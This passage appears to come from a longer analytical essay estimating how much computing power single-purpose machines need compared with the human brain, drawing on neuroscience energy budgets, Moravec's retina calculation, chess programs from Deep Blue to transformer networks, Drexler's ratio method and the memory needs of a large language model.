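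Reuse makes it harder to find f by adding up labelled regions, but it doesn't make f large. A circuit that serves ten tasks counts towards f for each of them, so the fractions for all of a person's abilities can add up to far more than 1 even if each task uses only a small part of the brain. The builder of a single-purpose machine cannot leave out a circuit just because it belongs to some other ability.

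### Brain-wide recordings in mice

fMRI averages over many thousands of neurons, so it can miss sparse activity. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration whose members run the same experiment with the same equipment, has looked for such activity with electrodes. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report its recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories.

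In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to centre the patch. It received a drop of water if it turned the wheel in the correct direction, and a burst of noise and a short wait if it did not. The patch was sometimes faint and sometimes invisible. After a practice period, 80% of the patches appeared on one side for 20 to 100 trials, then the favoured side switched without warning. The mice were correct in 81% of all trials and in 59% of those with an invisible patch, so they had learned to use the recent pattern as well as what they saw.

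The researchers inserted probes 699 times, covering 279 brain areas. They picked up signals from 621,733 sources and could confidently identify 75,708 of them as single neurons. In their main analysis, they examined how activity in 201 regions related to the events of each trial.

Only 0.5% of the neurons distinguished a patch on the left from one on the right in the first tenth of a second, after the researchers controlled for the mouse's choice and other related variables. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about 10% did. About 4% of neurons indicated which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel, and many of these were in the midbrain and hindbrain, far from the cortex. Movement and reward had much wider effects. A statistical model could estimate the wheel's speed from the activity in 163 of the 201 regions, and could detect whether the mouse had just received a reward from the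 activity in nearly all of them.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out the idea that only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. Newer work suggests the same. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) trained mice to make complicated sequences of licks and could reconstruct the movements from the activity of neurons in more than 20 brain regions.

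Widespread brain activity during a task does not necessarily mean that the task needs a lot of capacity. When a mouse turns a wheel, its brain may send copies of the command to other regions, its paws send back sensations, and its arousal changes. These effects can make the wheel's speed detectable in a region that contributes nothing to the decision. A machine that only has to answer "left" or "right" does not need paws or the signals that come from using them.

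Switching regions off is a better test of what a task requires. Meshulam and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, silencing regions that had seemed central to a decision sometimes had little effect on what the animals did. Other regions may have done the same work all along or taken it over, but either way the animals could manage without some of the tissue that was normally active. Meshulam and colleagues also report that most of the brain's activity did not vary with the task, and may reflect fidgeting or processes unrelated to the trials.

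The 0.5% and 4% figures don't give f for this task either, because they can leave out neurons that the task needs. A neuron that responds equally to patches on both sides may be essential for detecting a patch at all, yet it would not appear in either percentage. Many visual neurons respond only to one small part of the scene, and that part may not have contained a patch. The researchers also used deliberately simple statistical methods, and they warn that failing to find a signal in a region does not prove that it is absent. The recordings make it hard to believe that the decision happens in one small region, but they are compatible with an f of a few per cent spread over many regions.

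### The energy limit

A brain cannot run all its regions hard at the same time, because it lacks the energy. Lennie estimated how many spikes the human cortex can afford. Cells carry energy in molecules of ATP, and his calculation runs as follows:

1. From its glucose use, the cortex as a whole consumes about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute.
2. Half of this, 1.7 × 10^21, drives the pumps that keep sodium and potassium at the right levels inside and outside the cells.
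3. The pumps need 1.3 × 10^21 just to keep quiet cells ready to fire. This leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for the effects of spikes.
4. Each spike costs the pumps about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, mostly because it triggers currents at thousands of synapses.
5. Shared among 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, the remaining energy pays for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or one spike every six seconds.

Neurons that are busy with a task fire much faster than average. If firing strongly means producing ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to fire strongly at any moment, even if all the others are silent. The visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when a person watches a rich, flickering scene than when her eyes are closed. From this, Lennie calculated that between one in 63 and one in 25 of its neurons can fire strongly at once. He also calculated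 that if 3% of the neurons in each active area were firing strongly, less than 10% of the cortex could be active.

The result depends on many estimated quantities. When Lennie set several of them to rather extreme values that reduce the energy each spike uses, the average rate the energy supply could support rose to 0.94 spikes per second. One neuron in about 53 could then signal strongly, and if 3% of the neurons in each active area did so, around 60% of the cortex could be active. Under these values, it is still true that few neurons can fire fast at once, but active cortex is no longer limited to 10%.

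The limit also means that Bostrom's whole-brain estimate of 10^17 operations per second is much too high as a description of what a brain does on average. Bostrom assumes that 100 signals pass through each synapse per second. Lennie calculated that if every cortical neuron fired 100 times a second, the cortex would use 79 times its normal energy. At only 13 spikes per second, it would use more energy than the entire body does.

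Because total energy is nearly constant, a brain has to shift energy between regions as tasks change. As a result, f measured by tissue differs from f measured by spikes. Lennie's lower figure for the stimulated visual cortex is an average of 0.8 spikes per second per neuron. If all the visual areas, which make up a quarter of the cortex, fired at that rate, they would produce more spikes than his energy budget allows for the entire cortex. A scene probably stimulates only some of these areas that strongly, or the budget is too low. Even so, a region with a tenth of the tissue could produce much more than a tenth of the brain's spikes during its task.

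Changes in energy use during a task are a poor measure of f, since most of a region's energy use continues with or without the task. Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008), in *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, calculated from recordings in primates that noticing a movement, or a change in a vibration, alters local energy use by less than 6%. One reason is that some neurons fire faster when others slow down, so the total hardly changes. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* describes larger changes, with regional glucose use ranging from half the waking level in deep sleep to almost 50% above it during sensory stimulation. But a forecaster can infer very little from a change of less than 6% about how much of the region's processing the perception requires.

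### Silent neurons

If only one cortical neuron in 312 can signal strongly at a time, a machine might be able to do the same work with a three-hundredth of the brain's capacity. That depends on what the silent neurons are for.

Most of the silent neurons probably stand for things that are absent at the moment, though they could be spare. A neuron that fires for the word "train" is silent while the typist hears "bus", but she would lose something if it were gone. Lennie's calculations support this view, which the neuroscientist Horace Barlow had proposed decades earlier. When spikes use a lot of energy, the most energy-efficient code uses few spikes and many neurons. In one model that Lennie cites, the best proportion of active neurons is between 1% and 4% for a group that has to represent between 100 and 1,000 different things.

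Silent neurons of this kind are stored alternatives. A machine has to keep their connections in memory but doesn't have to calculate anything for them until they fire, so they add to the memory a task needs but very little to the throughput. Software that computes only when a spike arrives, like the kind Zanichelli and colleagues describe, takes advantage of this.

Any throughput estimate that uses a realistic average firing rate already includes the saving from having few neurons active at once. Lennie gives each cortical neuron about 17,500 synapses. At an average of 0.16 spikes per second, 1.9 × 10^10 neurons therefore produce about 5 × 10^13 synaptic events per second. If all of them fired at the strong rate of 50 spikes per second, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^16. A forecaster can divide the larger number by 312 to account for inactive neurons, but the smaller number already accounts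 for them, so reducing it again would count the same saving twice.

### How far a brain can reassign its tissue

The argument for single-purpose machines only works if a brain cannot freely reassign a region to another job. This is true from one minute to the next, but over longer periods brains can reassign regions to a surprising degree.

*Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites findings that, in people blind from birth, the visual cortex responds to the grammar of spoken sentences and to the difficulty of equations. It also describes an experiment in which sighted volunteers wore blindfolds and trained intensively in reading Braille for five days. Afterwards, magnetic pulses that disturbed their visual cortex also interfered with their sense of touch, so the region was contributing to touch rather than merely reacting to it. The brain probably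 could not have built long new pathways in five days, which suggests that the region already had some ability to process touch.

Learning a new skill can also take brain tissue away from an older ability, which may then have to move or shrink. People who cannot read respond to faces about equally in both hemispheres, according to *From Action to Cognition*, while literate people respond more strongly in the right. As people learn to read, reading gradually takes over tissue in the left hemisphere that would otherwise respond to faces.

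The most drastic case is surgery that removes or disconnects one whole hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy. Many of these children go on to talk, walk and attend school, though they usually have a weak hand and cannot see half of the visual field. If such a person still does a task as well as other people, half of the cortex is evidently enough for it, even if the task uses more of an intact brain. This suggests that f is about one half or less, unless the remaining hemisphere works much harder than it otherwise would.

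The typist still cannot use her visual cortex for typing when the dictation speeds up, because reorganizing the brain takes days at least, and the larger changes take a childhood. The assumption therefore holds for a person doing a task now, but less well for comparisons with lifelong specialists. If years of practice recruit extra tissue, f is larger for an expert than for a beginner, and a machine that has to match the expert needs enough capacity to match that larger share.

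### A range for two tasks

These findings give rough limits on f for recognising an object in a picture and for choosing a chess move. Both pairs of values are shares of the brain's energy use, which stands in for throughput, and are based on the cortex using 44% of that energy.

| Task | Low f | High f |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object in a picture | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Choosing a chess move | 0.02 | 0.5 |

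The low value for object recognition assumes that the task uses the primary visual cortex, which is 1.5% of the grey matter, and about the same amount of tissue for the later stages. Together these make up 3% of the cortex and use a little over 1% of the brain's energy. The amount for the later stages is a guess, but recognising objects in a still picture does not require the areas that follow movement or guide the hands. The high value of 0.2 includes every visual area, or 30% of the cortex, and assumes they all use 50% more energy than usual while the person looks. This is almost certainly too much for one task, so the true value is probably much lower.

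For chess, the low value covers only the ten core regions of the multiple-demand system in each hemisphere. If these are of average size, they occupy under 6% of the cortex and use about 2% of the brain's energy. One reason to leave out the rest of the brain is that a machine given the position as a list of pieces doesn't need to see the board or move a hand. But a strong player also recognises familiar patterns and remembers earlier games, and the core regions are unlikely to do all of that alone.

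The high value for chess adds the 17 weaker regions and all the visual areas, since players may use visual tissue to imagine positions. Together these come to 45% of the cortex, or 20% of the brain's energy. Including the cerebellum would bring the total to about a third, and memory structures would raise it further. Because a brain can also direct extra energy to the regions in use, one half is a reasonable upper limit. A higher value is hard to defend for most skills because some people live with only one hemisphere, though their cases aren't direct evidence about expert chess.

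At the low values of f, a machine needs less throughput than a whole brain if its overhead factor e is below 100 for object recognition or 50 for chess. At the high values, e must be below 5 for object recognition or 2 for chess. The ranges of f span factors of 20 and 25, much less than the factor of 10,000 in Carlsmith's range for the whole brain.

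## Estimates made from single tasks: the retina, chess, images and speech

Besides limits on f, the formula needs the overhead factor e, which depends on software and can't be inferred from anatomy. The best evidence comes from tasks that machines already do roughly as well as a person or a particular part of the brain. For these tasks, the machine's own throughput is the answer, so nobody has to estimate f × e × brain throughput.

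Most people who have studied these tasks wanted to scale up to an estimate for the whole brain. Their calculations are useful here because each starts with the requirement for a single task, and because the errors in the scaling show how much e can vary.

### Moravec's retina

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs already did similar work in the 1990s. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used it to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions:

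1. The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres. Each one carries signals from a small patch of the image and indicates a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (a motion).
2. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina seems to process about ten images per second. Matching it therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
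4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Only the figure of 100 instructions per detection comes from experience with working programs. The rate of ten images per second is a judgment about eyesight. Carlsmith explains that people stop seeing separate images at roughly that rate, but notes that Moravec acknowledged they can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. A machine that had to detect flicker might need five times the throughput.

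The factor of 100,000 is less secure. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A slab a full centimetre on each side would be about 1/30,000 of the brain, so he must have assumed one about half a centimetre across. He also gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a factor of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would lower his estimate for the brain a hundredfold, to 10^12 instructions per second. The choice between tissue and neurons also changed the cerebellum's share of the brain, from 10% to 80%.

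A machine built only to do the retina's job needs 1,000 MIPS, whatever the rest of the brain needs. Moravec also listed other visual jobs that robots of his day could do at different speeds. One MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to get a coarse sense of a three-dimensional space. He put finding objects in a cluttered bin at 10,000 MIPS, because computers with 10 MIPS had done it in about an hour and a machine a thousand times faster would take about four seconds. The most demanding of these visual jobs needs 10,000 times the throughput of the simplest.

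A computer running at 1,000 MIPS may not match the retina. Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to huge changes in brightness, and suppresses vision during the eyes' quick jumps from one point to another.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the retina's output, and these need far more operations per second. Carlsmith describes one from 2019 by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who recorded salamander retinas responding to natural scenes. They trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Its predictions correlated with the recordings at above 0.7, close to the retina's own reliability of 0.8. Predicting one second of one cell's output took about 2 × 10^10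 operations.

Cells can share most of that work, since adding a cell increases the computation only in the network's last layer. With the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the network needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Stephen Baccus, one of the researchers, could imagine a single network serving 676 cells, which would lower the figure to 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s per cell or somewhat more. A million cells would therefore need between 3 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 30,000 to 2 million times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Multiplying that range by 100,000 would put the whole brain at 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s or more, well above Carlsmith's plausible range.

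He treats these models as very weak evidence for such high requirements. They handle only small black-and-white images and do not adapt to changing light, and filling these gaps could push the figure even higher. But the modellers set out to predict nerve signals accurately, and a network that does this may use more computation than seeing requires. Most of the difference from Moravec's figure comes from this difference in aim. A device that has to send a patient's brain the signals a healthy eye would have sent may need much of this accuracy, but a robot that has to avoid the furniture doesn't. The retina makes up the same share of the brain in both cases, so the whole difference is in e.

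### Deep Blue and the efficiency of 1/30

Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's capacity, 100 million MIPS, against chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, its special chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer with 3 million MIPS would have, about 1/30 of the figure for the brain. Moravec regarded the two players as nearly equal in skill, so his estimate would be right if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. In a caption to a chart of chess ratings in *Agony to ecstasy*, Moravec (1998) called this plausible for Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else", and concluded that the chess result supports the estimate from the retina.

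The support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec calculated it from the two figures he was comparing, then judged it reasonable. Other figures for the brain's throughput also give believable efficiencies for someone playing a game that evolution did not prepare him for: about 1/3 at 10^13 operations per second, 1/300 at 10^15, and 1/30,000 at 10^17. Moravec's check would have failed clearly only if Deep Blue had needed more throughput than the whole brain was estimated to have.

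"Efficiency" also combines two quantities that the formula separates, the fraction of Kasparov's brain that worked on the game (f) and the throughput Deep Blue needed for the same work, relative to that part of the brain (e). The 1/30 is the product f × e. If f for chess is between 0.02 and 0.5, e is between about 1.7 and 0.07. On Moravec's figures, Deep Blue therefore used between about a fifteenth and 1.7 times the throughput that Kasparov's brain used for chess. This range for e applies to one program, Deep Blue, which was written with the methods of the 1990s.

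### Chess programs since Deep Blue

Later programs play better with less computing power. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) divides strong chess programs into three kinds. Stockfish, like Deep Blue, searches through moves and replies, skipping those that cannot affect its choice. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, also searches, but uses a neural network to suggest which moves to examine. The newest kind uses a network to pick a move directly from the position, without searching. On a rating list of April 2026, Stockfish scored 3652 and Leela 3444. Moravec's chart puts the world champion at just over 2700 in 1997. Ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable, but both programs would beat any human player.

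Stockfish uses the same basic method as Deep Blue. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Stockfish 17 combines traditional search with a neural network that helps it judge positions. Stockfish runs on ordinary desktop computers. If such a computer carries out roughly 10^10 to 10^11 instructions per second, it has between 1/300 and 1/30 of Deep Blue's throughput for chess. Had Moravec used Stockfish for his comparison, he would have had to put Kasparov's efficiency at 1/1,000 or less, and even that would be too high, because Stockfish is much stronger than Kasparov.

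Networks that play without search allow a more exact count because they use a fixed number of operations for each position. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) compared several in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. Some agents play the move that the network ranks highest. Others use the network to evaluate the position after every legal move, which takes about 20 times as many operations. The networks whose names begin with CF are their own, and GC-270M is an earlier one from DeepMind.

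| Agent | Operations per move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-6M, highest-ranked move | 2.1 × 10^8 | 2105 | 65.3% |
| AlphaZero's network, highest-ranked move | 1.8 × 10^9 | 1620 | 61.0% |
| CF-240M, highest-ranked move | 1.3 × 10^10 | 2347 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero's network, every legal move | 3.5 × 10^10 | 1853 | 82.1% |
| CF-240M, every legal move | 2.6 × 10^11 | 2385 | 97.6% |
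| GC-270M, every legal move | 4.3 × 10^11 | 2299 | 93.5% |

Monroe and Chalmers set these ratings by giving GC-270M the 2299 from its developers' own tests, so they are not on the scale used for human players. Against people on the website Lichess, the same network reached 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, which *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes as grandmaster level. CF-240M is slightly stronger than GC-270M and uses about a thirtieth of the operations. Machines have an advantage in fast games, however, and none of these results shows that a network without search could have beaten Kasparov in a slow match.

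Even so, CF-240M uses far less computation than Deep Blue did. If Deep Blue took three minutes over a move, it carried out the equivalent of about 5 × 10^14 instructions. CF-240M chooses a move with 1.3 × 10^10 floating-point operations, about 40,000 times fewer. Instructions and floating-point operations are different units, and Deep Blue may well have been the better player at that pace. If adjusting for both reduced the gap by a factor of 100, the network would still need about 400 times less computation.

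Part of the saving comes from building knowledge of chess into the network. CF-240M is a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. It compares each square of the board with every other. Most transformers for text or images treat nearby items as more closely related, but distance is a poor guide in chess, where a bishop can attack a square on the far side of the board but not the one beside it. Monroe and Chalmers therefore let the network learn a separate relation for each pair of squares. In tests on the small network, this chess-specific design raised the share of moves it predicted correctly by 1.83 percentage points over the simplest alternative, more than the 1.5 or so that doubling the network's size would have added.

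The rest of the saving comes from computing done beforehand. Monroe and Chalmers trained CF-240M on about 1.5 × 10^10 positions, which took some 2 × 10^20 operations, not counting those needed to adjust the parameters. Deep Blue would have needed two years to carry out that many instructions. The training positions came from games in which an older network played itself, searching 600 positions for every move. CF-240M learned from the results of those searches, so it does not search during a game.

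In one tournament game, Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still put its advantage at +7, where +3 corresponds to a chance of winning above 99%. CF-240M correctly evaluated the position as a draw in a single pass and assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only move that saves the game.

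The throughput that chess needs also depends on how well the machine has to play. CF-240M uses 60 times as many operations as CF-6M and is rated 242 points higher. Evaluating every legal move multiplies the operations by another 20 and adds only 38 points. A value of e for chess therefore means little without a stated standard of play.

### Drexler's ratio method

The engineer K. Eric Drexler extended the comparison to tasks closer to everyday human abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom's, he asked whether a computer running at 1 PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) has more capacity than a brain. NVIDIA began selling a machine of about that speed in 2017 for $150,000.

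Drexler wanted to avoid equating the firing of a synapse with a step of arithmetic. He therefore compared brains only with brains and machines only with machines. For each task he estimated the share of the brain's current activity that the task would need, and divided it by the share of the 1 PFLOP/s machine that a program needs for the same task:

R = (share of the brain) / (share of the machine).

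If R is above 1, the machine has more capacity than the brain, measured in units of that task.

Drexler's image case uses Google's Inception network, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes about as well as people do. At ten pictures per second, roughly the speed of human sight, it needs about 10 GFLOP/s (10^10 FLOP/s), or 10^-5 of the machine's capacity. Drexler puts the visual cortex at more than 10% of the brain and assumes that equivalent work would take about 1% of the visual cortex, or 10^-3 of the brain. On these figures, the machine could do the job 100,000 times at once, 100 times as many as the 1,000 a brain could manage if all its tissue were used for sorting pictures.

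He treated speech and translation in the same way:

| Task | Throughput needed (FLOP/s) | Share of the machine | Assumed share of the brain | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ten pictures per second | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 |
| Transcribing one speaker in real time | 10^9 | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 |

The speech program is Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which approached or exceeded human accuracy in English and Mandarin. Moravec describes a 1992 program, Sphinx II, that could follow any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a workstation with 15 MIPS, plus 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. Deep Speech 2 performs much better with only about ten times the throughput.

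As a cross-check, Drexler converted Moravec's retina estimate into the same terms and got an R of about 10. He thought R should be above 100, because the average part of the brain is presumably less active than a working retina. He concluded that a 1 PFLOP/s machine probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. His three cases put the brain at about 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s, at or just below the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

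Drexler admits that the share of the brain he assigns to each task is uncertain, and that no brain does quite the same task as any of the programs. Inception's early layers resemble the early stages of human vision, but its later layers do so less. Human vision also has a different field of view and resolution, and its later stages constantly send signals back to earlier ones. Deep Speech 2 transcribes words with little grasp of their meaning, and the translation program handles vocabulary, grammar and idiom without broader understanding. Drexler therefore invites readers to substitute their own values, and argues that any plausible value gives a similar conclusion.

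Drexler's margin is wide. R would fall below 1 for speech only if transcription took less than a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons, which is fewer than the 100,000 Moravec gives a housefly. For images, the limit is a hundred-thousandth of the brain, or about 860,000 neurons. The evidence on f suggests larger shares than Drexler used, with 0.01 to 0.2 of the brain for recognising an object and about 0.03 for transcription. Those shares would raise R to between 1,000 and 20,000 for images and to 30,000 for speech. Drexler used smaller shares to count only the part of human vision or hearing that corresponds to what the program does.

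### What the ratio leaves out

Uncertainty about f is the lesser difficulty. If M is the throughput a machine needs for the task and B is the brain's throughput, the earlier formula says that M = f × e × B. The task's share of Drexler's machine is M divided by 10^15, so

R = f × 10^15 / M = 10^15 / (e × B).

The share f cancels out, leaving the product of e and B. The method therefore measures the brain's capacity only if e is 1, meaning the program needs exactly as much throughput for the task as the brain does. If the program needs only a thousandth as much, the method will underestimate the brain's capacity by a factor of a thousand.

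The same calculation can be made for chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, one of Leela's networks, and describes it as playing at grandmaster level without search. The paper's direct evidence for this is modest, consisting of chess puzzles and a 5–0 result against a human player whose rating, above 2100, was well below grandmaster standard. BT4 has the same number and width of layers as CF-240M, so it should also need about 1.3 × 10^10 operations per move.

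At one move per second, the network would use 1.3 × 10^-5 of Drexler's machine. With f for chess between 0.02 and 0.5, R is between about 1,500 and 40,000. A brain would then have a throughput of only 2.5 × 10^10 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, below the lowest published estimate that AI Impacts collected. Hardly anyone would accept so low a figure, so it is more sensible to conclude that e for chess is far below 1. If the brain's throughput is 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate, the network needs less than a thousandth of the throughput that a player's brain uses for the game.

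Progress in software alone also changes the result. GC-270M, published in February 2024, and CF-240M, published that September, play chess about equally well. CF-240M needs 30 times fewer operations, so Drexler's method would give an estimate of the human brain's capacity 30 times lower than the one based on GC-270M.

Drexler could reply that chess is a special case and that his own tasks agree with one another. He argues that to reach the opposite conclusion, one would have to believe that a wide range of substantial abilities each take an implausibly small part of the brain. This is a good answer to doubts about his values of f but a weaker one to the view that e is small, because he did not choose his tasks at random. He could use only tasks that programs already did well by about 2017, and these were bound to be tasks that the affordable hardware of the time could handle, so his list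 would have left out abilities for which e is large.

Single-purpose machines remain just as promising, because their builders want a low e, and M is the number they need. The imaginary transcription machine, at a hundredth of a brain, would require 10^13 FLOP/s on Carlsmith's central estimate. Deep Speech 2 needs about 10^9, a ten-thousandth of that. For tasks that programs already do, then, specialised regions are only a small part of why a machine needs less capacity than a brain. With f at 0.03 for transcription, the brain's division of labour accounts for a factor of about 30. The remaining factor of about 30,000 comes from e, either because the program uses a method that needs less computation or because it does less than a human listener.

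### Carlsmith's doubts about scaling up

Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method. It includes Moravec's retina estimate and comparisons between image classifiers and the visual cortex. He trusts it less than estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, for three reasons.

One problem with these estimates is that nobody knows how much throughput it takes to reproduce fully what a piece of the brain does, as the retina models show. Another is that it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing. The visual cortex helps a person label a picture, as a network does when it picks one of 1,000 labels, but the person also sees how far away things are, which of them she could pick up and what is partly hidden behind what, so any share of the cortex assigned to labelling alone is a guess.

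Carlsmith's remaining doubt is that the retina may not be typical of the brain. Much of the uncertainty about how much computing neurons do comes from their dendrites, and some prominent kinds of dendritic processing don't occur in the retina. A conversion factor based on the retina could therefore be too low for the cortex even if it were exact for the retina.

He still takes the estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range for the whole brain is not much too low. An example elsewhere in his report helps to explain why the evidence is weak. ResNet-152, another image classifier, uses about 10^10 operations per picture, or 10^11 FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. If matching the brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, and classifying pictures took as much computation per neuron as the rest of what the brain does, the task would need only 10^-10 of the brain, or about nine neurons. That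 is absurd, so either the whole brain requires much less than 10^21 FLOP/s or classifying pictures takes much less computation per neuron than most of what the brain does. The functional method cannot show which explanation is right, which is a good reason to give it little weight.

His objections all concern extrapolating from the part to the whole. They matter less to someone building a machine to do only the part's work, although the first objection still applies, because the builder has to decide how much of that work the machine must reproduce.

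### The effect on forecast dates

On Moravec's figures, the best chess machine needed one-thirtieth of the throughput of a whole brain. Hardware that matches the chess machine must double in throughput about five more times to match the brain (2^5 = 32). This takes a little over seven years if throughput doubles every 18 months, or about five years if it doubles every 12 months, the rate Moravec observed in the late 1990s.

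AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) provides a more general way to calculate the lead. If H is the performance per dollar at which hardware matches the brain, C is today's performance per dollar, and R is now the factor by which performance per dollar grows each year, the waiting time in years is

T = log(H/C) / log R.

If hardware improves by a factor of R each year, dividing H by 30 shortens the wait by log 30 / log R years, whatever the values of H and C. AI Impacts found that the price of computing had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, much more slowly than its long-term rate of tenfold every four years.

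| Pace of hardware improvement | Lead from needing 30 times less |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months | 5 years |
| Tenfold every 4 years | 6 years |
| Doubling every 18 months | 7 years |
| Tenfold every 10 years | 15 years |
| Tenfold every 16 years | 24 years |

A low computing requirement therefore gives a longer lead, in years, when hardware improves slowly. The date when hardware becomes affordable is much less certain than that lead. AI Impacts calculated that affordable hardware for the whole brain would arrive anywhere from 2003 to 2058.

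When a task's M is known, uncertainty about the brain affects only one side of the comparison. If the brain's throughput were 10^15 operations per second instead of 10^14, Deep Blue would have needed about 1/300 of a brain. At 18 months per doubling, its lead over a whole-brain machine would grow from seven years to more than twelve, entirely because the whole-brain machine would arrive later.

A single-purpose machine can arrive even earlier if someone is willing to pay more for it. Moravec thought that nobody would use a computer costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he expected humanlike machines only when sufficient hardware cost about $1,000, in the 2020s. Deep Blue won in 1997, about 25 years earlier. The factor of 30 accounts for only five to seven of those years. Most of the rest is due to the difference in price, since IBM was willing to build an expensive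 machine for a famous match.

Software can delay a machine by even longer than this. Deep Speech 2 dates from 2015 and needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to run. According to Moravec, supercomputers performed 10^9 calculations per second in 1990, so a forecast based only on the running requirement might have been 25 years too early. Training the program took about 10^19 operations, by Drexler's estimate. The supercomputer of 1990 would have needed more than 300 years for that. The largest machines of 1998, at 10^12 calculations per second, could have done it in about four months, if anyone had known which network to train and had collected the recordings.

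By 2017, Drexler's $150,000 machine could do the same training in about three hours. He estimates that training the translation program on it would take about a hundred times as long, or nearly two weeks. The developer can then copy the trained program to any number of cheaper machines, as Moravec had foreseen when he imagined factory computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots they would train. The capacity needed to run a single-purpose program determines the earliest date it could work. For programs that learn, the date when somebody can afford the training is usually a better forecast.

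## Memory: what time-sharing does not reduce

The chess networks and the speech program need so little throughput that ordinary computers can run them. But capacity also includes memory and memory bandwidth, and time-sharing reduces neither. For example, the 1,000 processors that simulated a region with 10^12 synapses still had to store every connection strength, which takes a terabyte (10^12 bytes) at one byte each. They also had to fetch a strength for each of the region's 10^12 synaptic events per second, which means reading about a terabyte every second.

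Time-sharing works for addition circuits because any of them can do the same job. But a program that needs the strength of one connection cannot substitute the strength of another, and if it overwrites a stored number to save space, it must be able to recover that number.

A brain avoids most of this fetching because each synapse stores its own strength and uses it in place. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser whom Carlsmith interviewed, gave this difference as an example of how a conventional computer's design might add significant overhead. As Carlsmith understands it, throughput is often not the bottleneck in AI or in brain modelling.

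### What a single-purpose machine can leave out

A machine for one task does not need the rest of the brain's memories any more than it needs the rest of the brain's operations. The typist knows her grandmother's face and the way to the station, and the transcription machine can do without both. The formula for throughput therefore has a counterpart:

required memory = share of the brain's stored information that the task draws on × overhead × brain memory.

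This share may be larger than f, because silent neurons add to the memory a task needs but add little to its throughput. A task with a large stock of rarely used knowledge, such as words the typist hears once in ten years, can have a small f and still need a lot of memory.

Other tasks need little of either. CF-240M, a chess network that plays without searching, has about 240 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. At one byte each, they occupy 0.24 GB, which fits in a phone. The network applies most of the parameters it fetches to all 64 squares of the board, so it carries out about 54 operations for every byte of parameters, or 1.3 × 10^10 per move. At one move per second, it needs a bandwidth of only about 0.24 GB per second.

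### A worked example: Mistral Large 4

Large language models, at the other extreme, write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so the model normally has to finish one before it can start the next.

Mistral, a French AI company, released the parameters of its Large 4 model in October 2026 and describes it as a one-trillion-parameter model. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) gives more exact figures from the technical documentation of the preview: 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. For a single user who receives ten tokens per second, about twice the speed at which most people read, the requirements are roughly as follows:

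1. Memory: 1.05 × 10^12 parameters at one byte each take up 1.05 TB.
2. Operations: each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 2 × 49 × 10^9, or about 10^11, operations.
3. Throughput: ten tokens per second take about 10^12 FLOP/s.
4. Bandwidth: the processor has to read 49 GB of active parameters for each token, or 490 GB per second.

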